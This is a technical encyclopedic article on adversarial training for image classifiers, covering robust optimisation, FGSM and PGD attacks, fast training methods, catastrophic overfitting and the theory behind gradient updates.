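# Adversarial training: robust optimisation, distributionally robust optimisation and generative adversarial training

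## Adversarial examples and the worst-case loss

Adversarial training is a machine learning method for making a model withstand inputs altered to fool it. It fits the model to the worst versions of the training data that an opponent can produce within set limits, whereas ordinary training uses the data unaltered. In practice, the opponent is part of the training program. The method developed around image classifiers in the 2010s and builds on much older work in statistics and optimisation theory. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, still describe it as the de facto approach to training robust models.

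A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and gives each possible class a score. Its answer is the class with the highest score. The scores depend on adjustable numbers called weights, written together as θ. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the scores for an input x fit its correct label y. The loss is close to zero when the classifier gives the right class nearly all the probability, and large when it is confident and wrong. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss over the training examples small. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The risk is the expected loss on fresh data from the same source as the training examples, and ERM uses the average loss on those examples to estimate it. Inputs that the source almost never produces add almost nothing to the average, so a classifier can have a very low risk and still give absurd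 answers on them.

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues took images that a network classified correctly and used numerical optimisation to search for small changes that would alter its answer. The network misclassified the altered images, even though they looked the same as the originals to a person. Such inputs are called adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a well-known case in which moving each pixel value of a photograph by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a strong image classifier of the time.

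Szegedy and colleagues were also the first to propose training on adversarial examples, by adding them to the training set. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, training on a mixture of adversarial and clean examples improved the network somewhat, but was impractical at the time because each adversarial example needed its own computationally intensive optimisation.

Three image datasets recur in the experiments. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. The usual version of ImageNet contains more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

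### The robust objective

No classifier can be defended against arbitrary changes, since an opponent with no limits could replace a picture of a ship with a picture of a frog. The perturbation set S defines the changes an opponent may make to one input. It usually contains every change δ whose size, under some norm, is at most a radius ε. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an ℓ∞ limit lets the opponent change every pixel at once, each by up to ε. The usual ℓ∞ radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. An ℓ2 limit allows larger changes to a few pixels if the others barely change. Both norms are rather crude proxies for whether two images look the same to a person. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues,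 2017), which used the ℓ∞ norm, already listed better notions of perceptual similarity as future work.

With S fixed, the training problem takes the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. L(θ, x + δ, y) is the loss on the altered input, with the label unchanged because a small change to the input should not alter its correct label. "Max over δ in S" is the inner maximisation, in which the opponent finds, separately for each example, the permitted change that raises this loss most. E averages the resulting losses over pairs of inputs and labels, in practice over the training set, to give the robust loss. "Min over θ" is the outer minimisation, which searches for weights that make the robust loss small. If ε is zero, δ must be zero too, and the formula reduces to ERM.

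The maximum is inside the minimum, so the opponent moves second and knows the weights. This describes a white-box attacker, who can compute how the loss responds to each pixel. A black-box attacker has no access to the weights, but can query the model or build adversarial examples on a substitute network and try them on the target. The second method works surprisingly often, because networks with different designs and training data tend to misclassify the same adversarial examples.

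Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack and radius. The attack has to be specified because robust accuracy depends on it. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, had 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and 64% against black-box attacks transferred from other networks.

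If the true robust loss is close to zero, no change in S can fool the model, whatever method the attacker uses. Mądry and colleagues regard this guarantee as the formula's main attraction. However, the inner maximum usually cannot be computed for a neural network. Practical attacks such as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM, one step along the gradient) and projected gradient descent (PGD, several smaller steps) find a harmful change, but not necessarily the worst one. The loss they reach is therefore a lower bound on the robust loss, and accuracy under any particular attack is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst permitted changes.

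Training with random noise takes much less computation than maximising the loss over perturbations of the same size, but it gives little protection against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a radius of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Their ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples from the fast gradient sign method. Training with random noise left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, while training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%. The linear case below shows exactly why random changes mostly cancel out.

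### From Wald to neural networks

Preparing for the worst case is an old idea in statistics. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) treated a statistical decision as a zero-sum game between the statistician and an opponent who picks the probability distribution that produces the data. The statistician knows only that the distribution belongs to a given class, and one way to choose a procedure is to minimise the largest possible risk. Because the opponent picks a whole distribution rather than a change to one observation, Wald's game is closer to what is now called distributionally robust optimisation than to the formula above.

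Engineering design led to the same structure. In *Robust Convex Optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) considered problems whose data the designer knows only roughly. They put the possible data in an uncertainty set and looked for the decision with the best guaranteed value over that set. Their example is a cantilever arm made of thin bars, arranged to be as stiff as possible under one expected load. The optimal arm carries that load well, but a force ten times smaller in an unexpected place makes its compliance (the energy stored in the deformation, a measure of how far the arm gives way) more than 3,000 times larger. The robust design performs 0.24% worse under the expected load and stays almost as stiff under any of the small loads. The optimal arm resembles an accurate classifier that fails on a tiny, well-chosen change to its input. In a later study of 90 standard linear programs,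 Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) found that the ordinary optimal solutions were similarly fragile and that robust solutions performed almost as well, though the second finding did not carry over to neural networks.

Several groups were training linear classifiers against worst-case disturbances of their inputs in the early 2000s, well before 2013. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) built on that work and described spam senders as opponents who deliberately alter messages to get past a filter.

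Goodfellow and colleagues mentioned the min-max view for neural networks in 2014, mainly as an interpretation of their training procedure. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, made it the training objective for general losses and norms. In the same year Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, derived the procedure from robust optimisation and showed that earlier recipes for training on adversarial examples were special cases of it. The formula that Mądry and colleagues used in 2017 was therefore not new. They mostly added evidence that it could be solved well enough for deep networks to be worthwhile.

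### The linear case

For a linear classifier the inner maximum has an exact solution. Take two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and a score w·x + b that should be positive for the first class and negative for the second. The margin is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the answer is right. A change δ to the input adds y(w·δ) to the margin, and w·δ is just the sum of the products wⱼδⱼ over the coordinates. The opponent can therefore treat each coordinate on its own. Under an ℓ∞ limit the most harmful choice is to move each one by the full ε, against the sign of its weight if y is +1 and along it if y is −1:

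worst δ = −y · ε · sign(w)

Perturbing coordinate j then lowers the margin by ε|wⱼ|, and perturbing all the coordinates together lowers it by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Neither the worst perturbation nor the reduction in margin depends on the input x, so both are the same for every example in a class.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input values. If the weights have a mean absolute size of 0.01 and ε is 8/255, the worst-case shift in a linear model's score is 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. In logistic regression, which turns a score into a probability, this shift can move an example's score from 0.5 to −0.46 and lower the probability of the correct class from 62% to 39%, though no input value changes by more than about 3% of its range. If each value instead changes by +ε or −ε at random, and the weights all have the same absolute size, the typical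 shift is only about 0.017, which is about 55 times smaller. The worst-case shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the typical random shift grows only with its square root.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6%, but worst-case perturbations of radius 0.25, which leave the digits readable, raised it to 99%.

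Putting the worst δ back into the logistic loss removes the inner maximisation altogether. The ordinary loss on one example is ln(1 + exp(−margin)), and the robust loss is

ln(1 + exp(−margin + ε‖w‖₁))

Training now penalises large weights, as does the L1 penalty (the lasso), which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the total loss. But here the penalty is inside the loss function, so it fades once the model is confidently right, whereas an L1 penalty outside the loss never does. With the shift of 0.96 from above, the loss rises by 0.59 for an example exactly on the decision boundary, but by 0.004 for an example with a margin of 6. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that the L1 penalty overestimates the damage an opponent can do, and more so in deep networks. On MNIST their networks trained well against perturbations of 0.25, but even a coefficient of 0.0025 for an L1 penalty on the first layer was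 too strong and left the error on the training set above 5%.

Whether the penalty ends up inside or outside the loss depends on how the opponent's budget works. The formula above gives each example its own budget, so the opponent can perturb all of them by the full ε at once. Xu and colleagues instead let the examples share one total budget. They studied the support vector machine, a linear classifier with a slightly different loss, and proved that when no straight boundary separates the data perfectly, the worst case is exactly the ordinary loss plus an ordinary norm penalty. In that setting, standard regularisation therefore defends against an opponent with a limited total budget.

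Other norms and losses follow the same pattern. An ℓ2 limit gives a shift of ε‖w‖₂ instead of ε‖w‖₁, and in general the shift is ε times the dual norm of the weights. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) showed that, for linear regression with squared error, the robust loss on one example is (|error| + ε × dual norm of the weights)². On a data set of 442 diabetes patients, ℓ∞ training gave coefficients almost identical to those of the lasso, many of them exactly zero. Training with an ℓ2 limit resembled ridge regression, which penalises squared weights, except that a large enough radius drove every coefficient to zero.

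The penalty also changes which features the model uses. Feng and Paudice analyse a toy data set with two points of the same class, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), and a perturbation radius of 1/4. Ordinary logistic regression without an intercept tends towards weights in the ratio 2 to 1, whereas adversarial training tends towards a weight on the first feature alone. The opponent can reduce the second feature of the first point to zero, so the model cannot rely on that feature. Feng and Paudice prove that this difference in direction persists for any constant step size, as long as some linear classifier can separate the classes even after the worst perturbations.

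It is less clear how much of this carries over to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly around each input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this premise by computing exactly where a network's output stops being linear along a line through input space. The output bent more often in the direction of the FGSM attack than in random directions, which is the opposite of what the linear explanation requires. The link to regularisation seems to hold up better. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) builds on a result that, for two-class classification, recasts adversarial training as ordinary training plus a penalty on a kind of length of the decision boundary, even if the classifier is nonlinear. However, the closed form is lost for nonlinear models, and *Kernel Learning with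 Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) points out that their inner maximisation is in general intractable. The paper recovers an exact solution for one family of nonlinear models, but only by letting the opponent disturb the model's internal features instead of the input.

### What the opponent may change

So far, the opponent has altered each input separately, within its own small set. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) lets the opponent choose the whole data distribution, as Wald's opponent did, from an uncertainty set around the observed distribution. That set may contain all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. The opponent can then move some examples a long way and leave others alone, much as with the shared budget of Xu and colleagues.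 Alternatively, the set may contain only different weightings of the observed examples, so the opponent can give a neglected subgroup more weight but cannot change the examples themselves.

In generative adversarial training, the opponent is a second neural network, which acts by updating its own weights. The generator makes artificial samples, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real data. The min-max form is the same, but the usual aim is to train a generator whose samples look real rather than a classifier that is hard to fool.

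## How the attack is computed during training

Before each weight update, the training program approximates the inner maximisation for the current examples. It searches for a harmful δ using the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL. This gradient has one number per input value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Backpropagation can compute it, just as it computes the gradients for ordinary weight updates. The methods below differ mainly in how many gradients they compute for each example. That number determines most of the computation needed for training, but computing too few gradients can leave a network with no robustness.

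### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow and colleagues carried the exact solution for linear classifiers over to networks. Near the input x, they replaced the loss with its linear approximation, L(θ, x, y) + ∇ₓL · δ. As in the linear case, the δ that makes this approximation largest under an ℓ∞ limit moves every input value by the full ε:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

For a deep network, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) approximates the worst-case perturbation. The approximation is good as long as the loss is close to linear across the whole perturbation set.

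FGSM needs only one gradient per example, so Goodfellow and colleagues could generate fresh adversarial examples at every update. They minimised the equally weighted average of the clean loss and the loss on the FGSM example. On MNIST this produced the adversarial error of 17.9% mentioned above, and it also improved accuracy on unaltered digits. The clean error of their first network fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network had a clean error of 1.14% with ordinary training and averaged 0.782% over five adversarially trained runs. On its remaining mistakes under attack, the network still gave the wrong class an average probability of 81.4%. The 17.9% error was measured under FGSM, the attack used in training, and does not imply a low error under a stronger attack.

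Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, showed that training on one-step examples can give almost no protection against a multi-step attack. They trained Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, on one-step examples that pushed each image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. Under this attack, with a radius of 8/255, training raised accuracy from 27.2% to 74.5%, while accuracy on unmodified images fell by less than a percentage point. When they attacked the same network with many small steps instead of one large step, its accuracy was 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary network.

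Kurakin and colleagues also found that networks trained on standard FGSM examples became more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, an effect they named label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, and a single step is so simple and predictable that a network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. By their definition, a label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies one made without it. The effect disappeared when the attack took several steps or did not use the true label. Kurakin and colleagues then went back to the MNIST network from 2014 and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test digits at a radius of 0.3, too few to stand out among the other errors.

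They also observed that a network trained with one fixed ε became robust only at that ε, so they drew a random ε for each example. This observation became important again a decade later.

The radius ε largely determines whether one step is enough. Mądry and colleagues found that for small ε the loss is often linear enough that FGSM finds a point close to the one a longer search would find. For large ε, their FGSM-trained networks fitted the FGSM examples, performed poorly on clean images and had no robustness to multi-step attacks.

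### Several steps with projection

Projected gradient descent (PGD) computes a new gradient for each of its small steps. For an ℓ∞ limit it works as follows:

1. Choose a random starting δ, with each coordinate between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ, and move each coordinate of δ by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Project δ back onto the perturbation set by clipping each coordinate to the range from −ε to ε. If the input is an image, also keep each pixel within its valid range.
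4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until K steps are complete.

The attack is called projected gradient descent (PGD) even though it increases the loss, because increasing the loss is the same as descending on its negative. PGD-7 is PGD with seven steps.

In this example, the attack starts at the input (0.50, 0.20), without a random start, and uses a radius of 0.03 and a step size of 0.02. The first value must stay between 0.47 and 0.53, and the second between 0.17 and 0.23. If the gradient signs are (+, −), the first step leads to (0.52, 0.18). If the signs stay the same, the second step leads to (0.54, 0.16), which is outside the limits, so clipping brings it back to (0.53, 0.17).

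FGSM would have reached the same corner in one step, because the signs did not change. If the second sign had flipped to + at (0.52, 0.18), PGD would have moved to (0.53, 0.20), while FGSM would still have gone to (0.53, 0.17), where the loss may well be lower. The additional gradients therefore help only if the loss surface is curved inside the perturbation set.

By 2017, Kurakin and colleagues had already tried training on multi-step attacks. They reported that it took a lot of computation, produced no robustness and noticeably reduced accuracy on clean examples. They suggested that much larger models might be necessary.

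### The experiments of Mądry and colleagues

For a deep network, the loss as a function of δ can have many peaks, and PGD climbs whichever one is near its starting point. If the peaks differed greatly in height, a network trained against PGD could remain vulnerable to an attacker who found a higher one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The runs ended at many different peaks, about as far apart as randomly chosen points in the perturbation set, but the final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This held for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, though the losses were much lower for the adversarially trained ones.

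They then trained on PGD examples alone, with no clean ones. For MNIST they used 40 steps of 0.01 and a radius of 0.3, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of 2 and a radius of 8, on a scale from 0 to 255. Seven steps of 2 add up to 14, which is more than enough to get from the original image to the edge of the set. They updated the weights using the loss gradient at the attacked images. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, partly justifies this.

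| Attack on the trained network | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| Strongest white-box attack tried | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

With ordinary training, the MNIST network had an accuracy of 99.2% on clean images but only 6.4% under FGSM. The robust MNIST network therefore lost very little clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the network trained by the same method still misclassified more than half of the images under attack, and its clean accuracy was about eight points below the 95.2% from ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues called this robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory".

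Network size strongly affected the results. The smallest MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues tried had two convolutional layers, with two and four filters. Ordinary training could turn it into an accurate classifier, but under PGD training it gave the same class for every image. A robust classifier has to keep its decision boundary away from a whole box around each training example, which takes a more complicated boundary than separating the examples themselves. A network too small to represent such a boundary can still limit its robust loss by giving every input the same class, since no perturbation can then change its answer. The robust loss fell as the researchers repeatedly doubled the size of the network.

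### What robustness to a first-order adversary means

A first-order attack uses only the values and gradients of the loss. Because the peaks PGD found were so similar in height, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other first-order attack would find much higher ones. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand all first-order attacks. They compared this restriction to first-order attacks with the assumption in cryptography that attackers have limited computing power.

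The conjecture is plausible but not a guarantee. As Mądry and colleagues acknowledged, 100,000 random starts could miss a very high peak that occupies a tiny part of the perturbation set. Attackers can also use methods other than gradients and make changes outside the perturbation set. PGD can fail because a network's gradients are uninformative, even though adversarial examples exist nearby (gradient masking). The results in the table also call for some caution, since accuracy on MNIST fell by almost four points when the attack had more steps and restarts than in training.

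### The cost and two shortcuts

Training time depends mostly on the number of forward passes, which compute the loss, and backward passes, which compute gradients. An ordinary weight update takes one of each. PGD with K steps adds K of each, so training takes about K + 1 times as much computation. The factor is 2 for FGSM, 8 for PGD-7 and 41 for the MNIST setting of Mądry and colleagues. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, measured 780 minutes for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes for PGD-7, about seven times as long. They also cite an earlier ImageNet model trained with 30-step attacks on 128 GPUs, which took 31 times as much computation as ordinary training.

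Ordinary training already does most of the computation that FGSM needs. The backward pass runs from the loss to the first layer to compute the weight gradients, and continuing it to the input adds very little computation. "Free" adversarial training therefore uses each backward pass both to update the weights and to move δ one step. If it trained on each minibatch (the small group of examples behind one weight update) only once, each image would get only one attack step per pass over the dataset, so Shafahi and colleagues train on the same minibatch m times in a row. They also divide the number of passes over the dataset by m, which keeps total computation about the same as in ordinary training.

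With m = 8, free training on CIFAR-10 took 785 minutes. The network had 86.0% clean accuracy and 46.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for PGD-7 training. On ImageNet, with a radius of 2/255 and m = 4, free training took about two days on four GPUs. The network had 43.4% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was 64.4%, compared with 76.0% for ordinary training. But at a radius of 4/255, training with two PGD steps gave 36.4% robust accuracy, compared with 31.9% for free training, though it took about three and a half times as long.

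When free training moves on to a new minibatch, it starts from the perturbations left over from the previous one, which were made for different images. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, saw little reason why these should be good starting points, and guessed that what mattered was simply not starting from zero. They therefore went back to FGSM and gave it a random start:

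δ₀ = a random point in the perturbation set

δ = clip(δ₀ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ₀, y)), −ε, ε)

FGSM training takes two forward and two backward passes per update. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation radius of 8/255, starting the perturbation at zero gave 0.0% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with 10 restarts. A random start raised this to 44.0%, and adding a slightly longer step of 10/255 raised it to 46.1%, with 83.8% clean accuracy after 12 minutes of training.

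Wong and colleagues concluded that random-start FGSM was as effective as PGD training, but in their own results PGD-7 did slightly better, reaching 50.7% robust accuracy in 69 minutes with the same accelerated recipe. They estimated that the original code of Mądry and colleagues would take 4,966 minutes on their hardware. With lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, PGD-7 reached 45% robust accuracy in 17.5 minutes, and random-start FGSM took 6.3 minutes. Most of the speed-up therefore came from the general training recipe and from stopping after far fewer passes over the data. Replacing PGD-7 with random-start FGSM made training a little less than three times as fast.

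The gain was larger on ImageNet, where Wong and colleagues' full recipe took 12 hours and free training took 52. Robust accuracy at a radius of 2/255 was almost the same, at 43.4% for their recipe and 43.3% for free training. To check that the robustness was real, they also used an exact solver on small MNIST networks. At a radius of 0.1, it proved that 96.8% of test digits were safe after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training.

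### Catastrophic overfitting

Random-start FGSM is sensitive to step size. When Wong and colleagues increased the step from 10/255 to 16/255, accuracy against PGD attacks fell from 46.1% to 0.0%, while clean accuracy rose slightly. They called this failure catastrophic overfitting. It happens suddenly, partway through a training run that had been going well.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) recorded one such collapse. Around the 23rd epoch (pass over the training data) of FGSM training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who measured accuracy only under FGSM would have thought that the network had become much more robust.

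A one-dimensional example shows how this is possible. Suppose an input has a single value, the radius is 8, and the loss rises until the perturbation reaches 4 and then falls. FGSM jumps to 8, where the loss is low, while PGD with steps of 2 reaches the peak at 4. Lowering the loss throughout the perturbation set makes the network robust, but weight updates can also reduce the FGSM training loss without doing so, by bending the loss surface so that the loss is low at the one point FGSM visits.

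Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found that a collapsed network trained with a radius of 8/255 resisted FGSM perturbations of 6/255 but failed at 2/255. They call this epsilon overfitting. Kurakin and colleagues saw a similar effect in 2016, when networks trained with a fixed ε became robust only at that ε.

FGSM is exact if the input gradient is the same everywhere in the perturbation set, in other words if the loss is locally linear. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how far this holds by comparing the gradient at an example with the gradient at a random nearby point:

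gradient alignment = average of cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η)), with η random in the perturbation set

The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. During the collapse, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. Networks start training with high alignment, which explains why FGSM works at first.

Wong and colleagues had suggested that a random start helps by exposing the network to more varied perturbations, including ones inside the box rather than only at its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD perturbation to a corner. Robust accuracy hardly changed (50.6%, against 50.5% for normal PGD training), so variety was not essential. They argued that a random start followed by clipping helps because it makes the average perturbation shorter, and the linear approximation is better over shorter distances. With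 the recommended settings, the average length matches that of an FGSM step of about 7/255 instead of 8/255. With early stopping, FGSM without a random start reached 36.4% robust accuracy using the full step and 45.4% using a step of 7/255, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start.

A random start therefore only raises the radius at which training collapses. In their experiments it raised the largest workable radius from 6/255 to 9/255, and robust accuracy was zero again at 10/255. Free training and two-step PGD also collapsed, at larger radii. Shallow networks can also fail. A network with one convolutional layer and four filters collapsed after one filter became an edge detector that strongly amplifies small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

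Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss that grows as gradient alignment falls. It prevented catastrophic overfitting at every radius they tried, up to 32/255. However, minimising the penalty requires differentiating through a gradient, which makes training about three times slower than plain FGSM training and removes much of FGSM's speed advantage. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also distinguish catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting, a slower decline in test robustness during long training that GradAlign did not prevent.

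### Cheaper training since 2025

Many other remedies followed, but they were hard to compare because they were tested with different network sizes, training lengths and data. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than 20 methods and trained the same network with each for 100 epochs. They measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Some of their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs, are below.

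| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 minutes |
| LIET (single-step) | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 minutes |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 minutes |
| Free | 75.2% | 44.3% | 33 minutes |
| Random-start FGSM | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 minutes |
| Plain FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 minutes |

Plain FGSM's accuracy did not end at zero here because the benchmark keeps the weights from the epoch with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images. LIET, which removes label information during training, came within half a point of PGD in little more than a third of the time. Pan and Yao helped develop LIET, so an independent replication would be useful, but several other single-step methods also came close to 50%. Without weight averaging, PGD fell to 44.3%, a drop larger than the gap between the best single-step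 methods and the best PGD result.

Reliability is still a problem. The AutoAttack accuracy of random-start FGSM had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across the three runs. NuAT reached 50.1% on CIFAR-10 but only 14.4% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. PGD with averaged weights reached 26.9% on CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, GradAlign took longer than PGD.

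Two papers from 2026 try to detect catastrophic overfitting as it begins. In one of them, Teymourian and colleagues compare the input gradients before and after the attack step. Training already does nearly all the work of calculating both gradients, so the comparison adds almost no computation. In one run, their alignment started to fall about 50 batches before the FGSM and PGD accuracies visibly separated. The paper's training method, SORA, uses the same gradients to shorten the attack step when the loss surface becomes more curved. It also draws a random step size for each pixel so that the network cannot adapt to one fixed distance. Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA prevented catastrophic overfitting across datasets and network designs without retuning.

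Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, studied the weights instead of the input gradients. Using frequent checkpoints, Pan found that the collapse took about 75 batches, roughly a fifth of an epoch. Pan then compared the current weights with a running average of recent weights, which stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. The training loss therefore does very little to push the weights back towards the robust region. This fits Andriushchenko and Flammarion's account, since losing robustness barely changes a loss computed with a failed attack.

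Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best value. Combined with a modified single-step method, it reached 50.45% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 1.05 hours, while PGD training took about two hours. Two of four runs collapsed without resets, and none of four collapsed with them. Pan notes that four runs are too few to rule out a true collapse rate as high as 53% with resets, which is no better than the rate observed without them. A comparison on a single random seed is more convincing. With a threshold of eight points, the run recovered and finished at 50.6%, but with a threshold of ten, the reset came one epoch later and the run finished at 7.9%. Resets did not fix plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights also lost their robustness.

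Another way to save computation is to attack fewer examples. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, run a ten-step PGD attack on only a quarter of each minibatch and use the other examples unaltered. They favour examples with a small margin, where the correct class scores close to its nearest rival. On CIFAR-10 this gave 40.3% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, while attacking every example gave 38.0% and attacking a random quarter gave 30.2%. Choosing the examples well clearly helped, but the baseline of attacking every example is weak. Mądry and colleagues had reached 45.8% in 2017, though with a larger network and a 20-step attack. Training took 199 minutes instead of 256, a reduction of 22%, which Ye and colleagues describe as nearly twofold. By a count of passes, it should have taken about a third as long as attacking every example.

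Other work reduces the computation needed for each attack. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) reports results comparable to those of full adversarial training with 30% of the original computation budget. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) avoids differentiating with respect to the input. On MNIST, its method takes about as much computation as training with 2.8 PGD steps, or 8.7 times less than the usual 40-step training, though single-step methods take even less.

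The benefit of additional steps depends on the task. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) applied random-start FGSM to world models, which predict how an environment will respond to actions. PGD with two or three steps did not consistently do better than FGSM, although it needs 1.5 to 2 times as many backward passes.

For large pretrained models, memory has become a constraint as well as time. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) describes methods that leave the pretrained weights fixed and train only small added modules on adversarial examples. This reduces the memory needed for weight updates, but each step of a PGD attack still requires a forward and backward pass through the whole network.

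## How the model is updated on the attacked examples

After the attack, the program has a perturbation for each example in the minibatch and must change the weights to lower the loss. Most programs do this outer minimisation by treating the attacked inputs as training data and taking an ordinary gradient step. They ignore the fact that every change to the weights can also change which perturbation is worst. A theorem that Danskin published in the 1960s largely justifies this, although its assumptions do not quite hold for neural networks. Later methods mostly keep the gradient step but change the loss or the point at which the program computes the gradient.

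### Danskin's theorem

For a single example, the robust loss is φ(θ) = max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y). If exactly one perturbation δ* reaches the maximum, Danskin's theorem gives

∇φ(θ) = ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

The gradient of the maximum is the gradient of the loss at the maximiser, δ*. When the weights change very slightly, the resulting shift in δ* has no first-order effect on the loss, so the program can hold δ* fixed while it differentiates. It can solve the inner problem first and then backpropagate through the solution, as Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) explain in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*.

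The theorem requires a loss whose gradient changes continuously with the weights, and a perturbation that attains the maximum. Neural networks usually violate both conditions. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it has a kink at zero. PGD finds local peaks instead of the global maximum. Mądry and colleagues argued that training practically never lands exactly on a kink. They also noted that a local peak is the true maximum over some smaller part of the perturbation set, so the theorem still applies to an opponent confined to that part. The step then lowers the loss at the adversarial example that PGD found, but not necessarily elsewhere in the set.

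Their main evidence was empirical. The training loss on PGD examples fell steadily on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with sharp drops on CIFAR-10 when they reduced the learning rate. A falling loss under the training attack is weak evidence by itself, since the FGSM loss also falls during catastrophic overfitting. The networks also kept much of their accuracy under longer attacks than the one used in training, which is more convincing.

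Mądry and colleagues also stated that the step lowers the robust loss even when several perturbations tie for the maximum. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that this is false. Suppose two perturbations of the same input tie, with weight gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2). A step against the first gradient, in the direction (−1, −2), lowers the first loss at a rate of 5 but raises the second at a rate of 3, so the robust loss rises however small the step. A step in the direction (−1, 0) would lower both losses.

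Near-ties are common, though exact ties may be rare. In the lecture *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher, one of Latorre's co-authors, points to the distant peaks of similar height that Mądry and colleagues had taken as a reason to trust PGD. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that near-ties are a problem because a step that makes the model less sensitive to one adversarial example can make it more sensitive to others.

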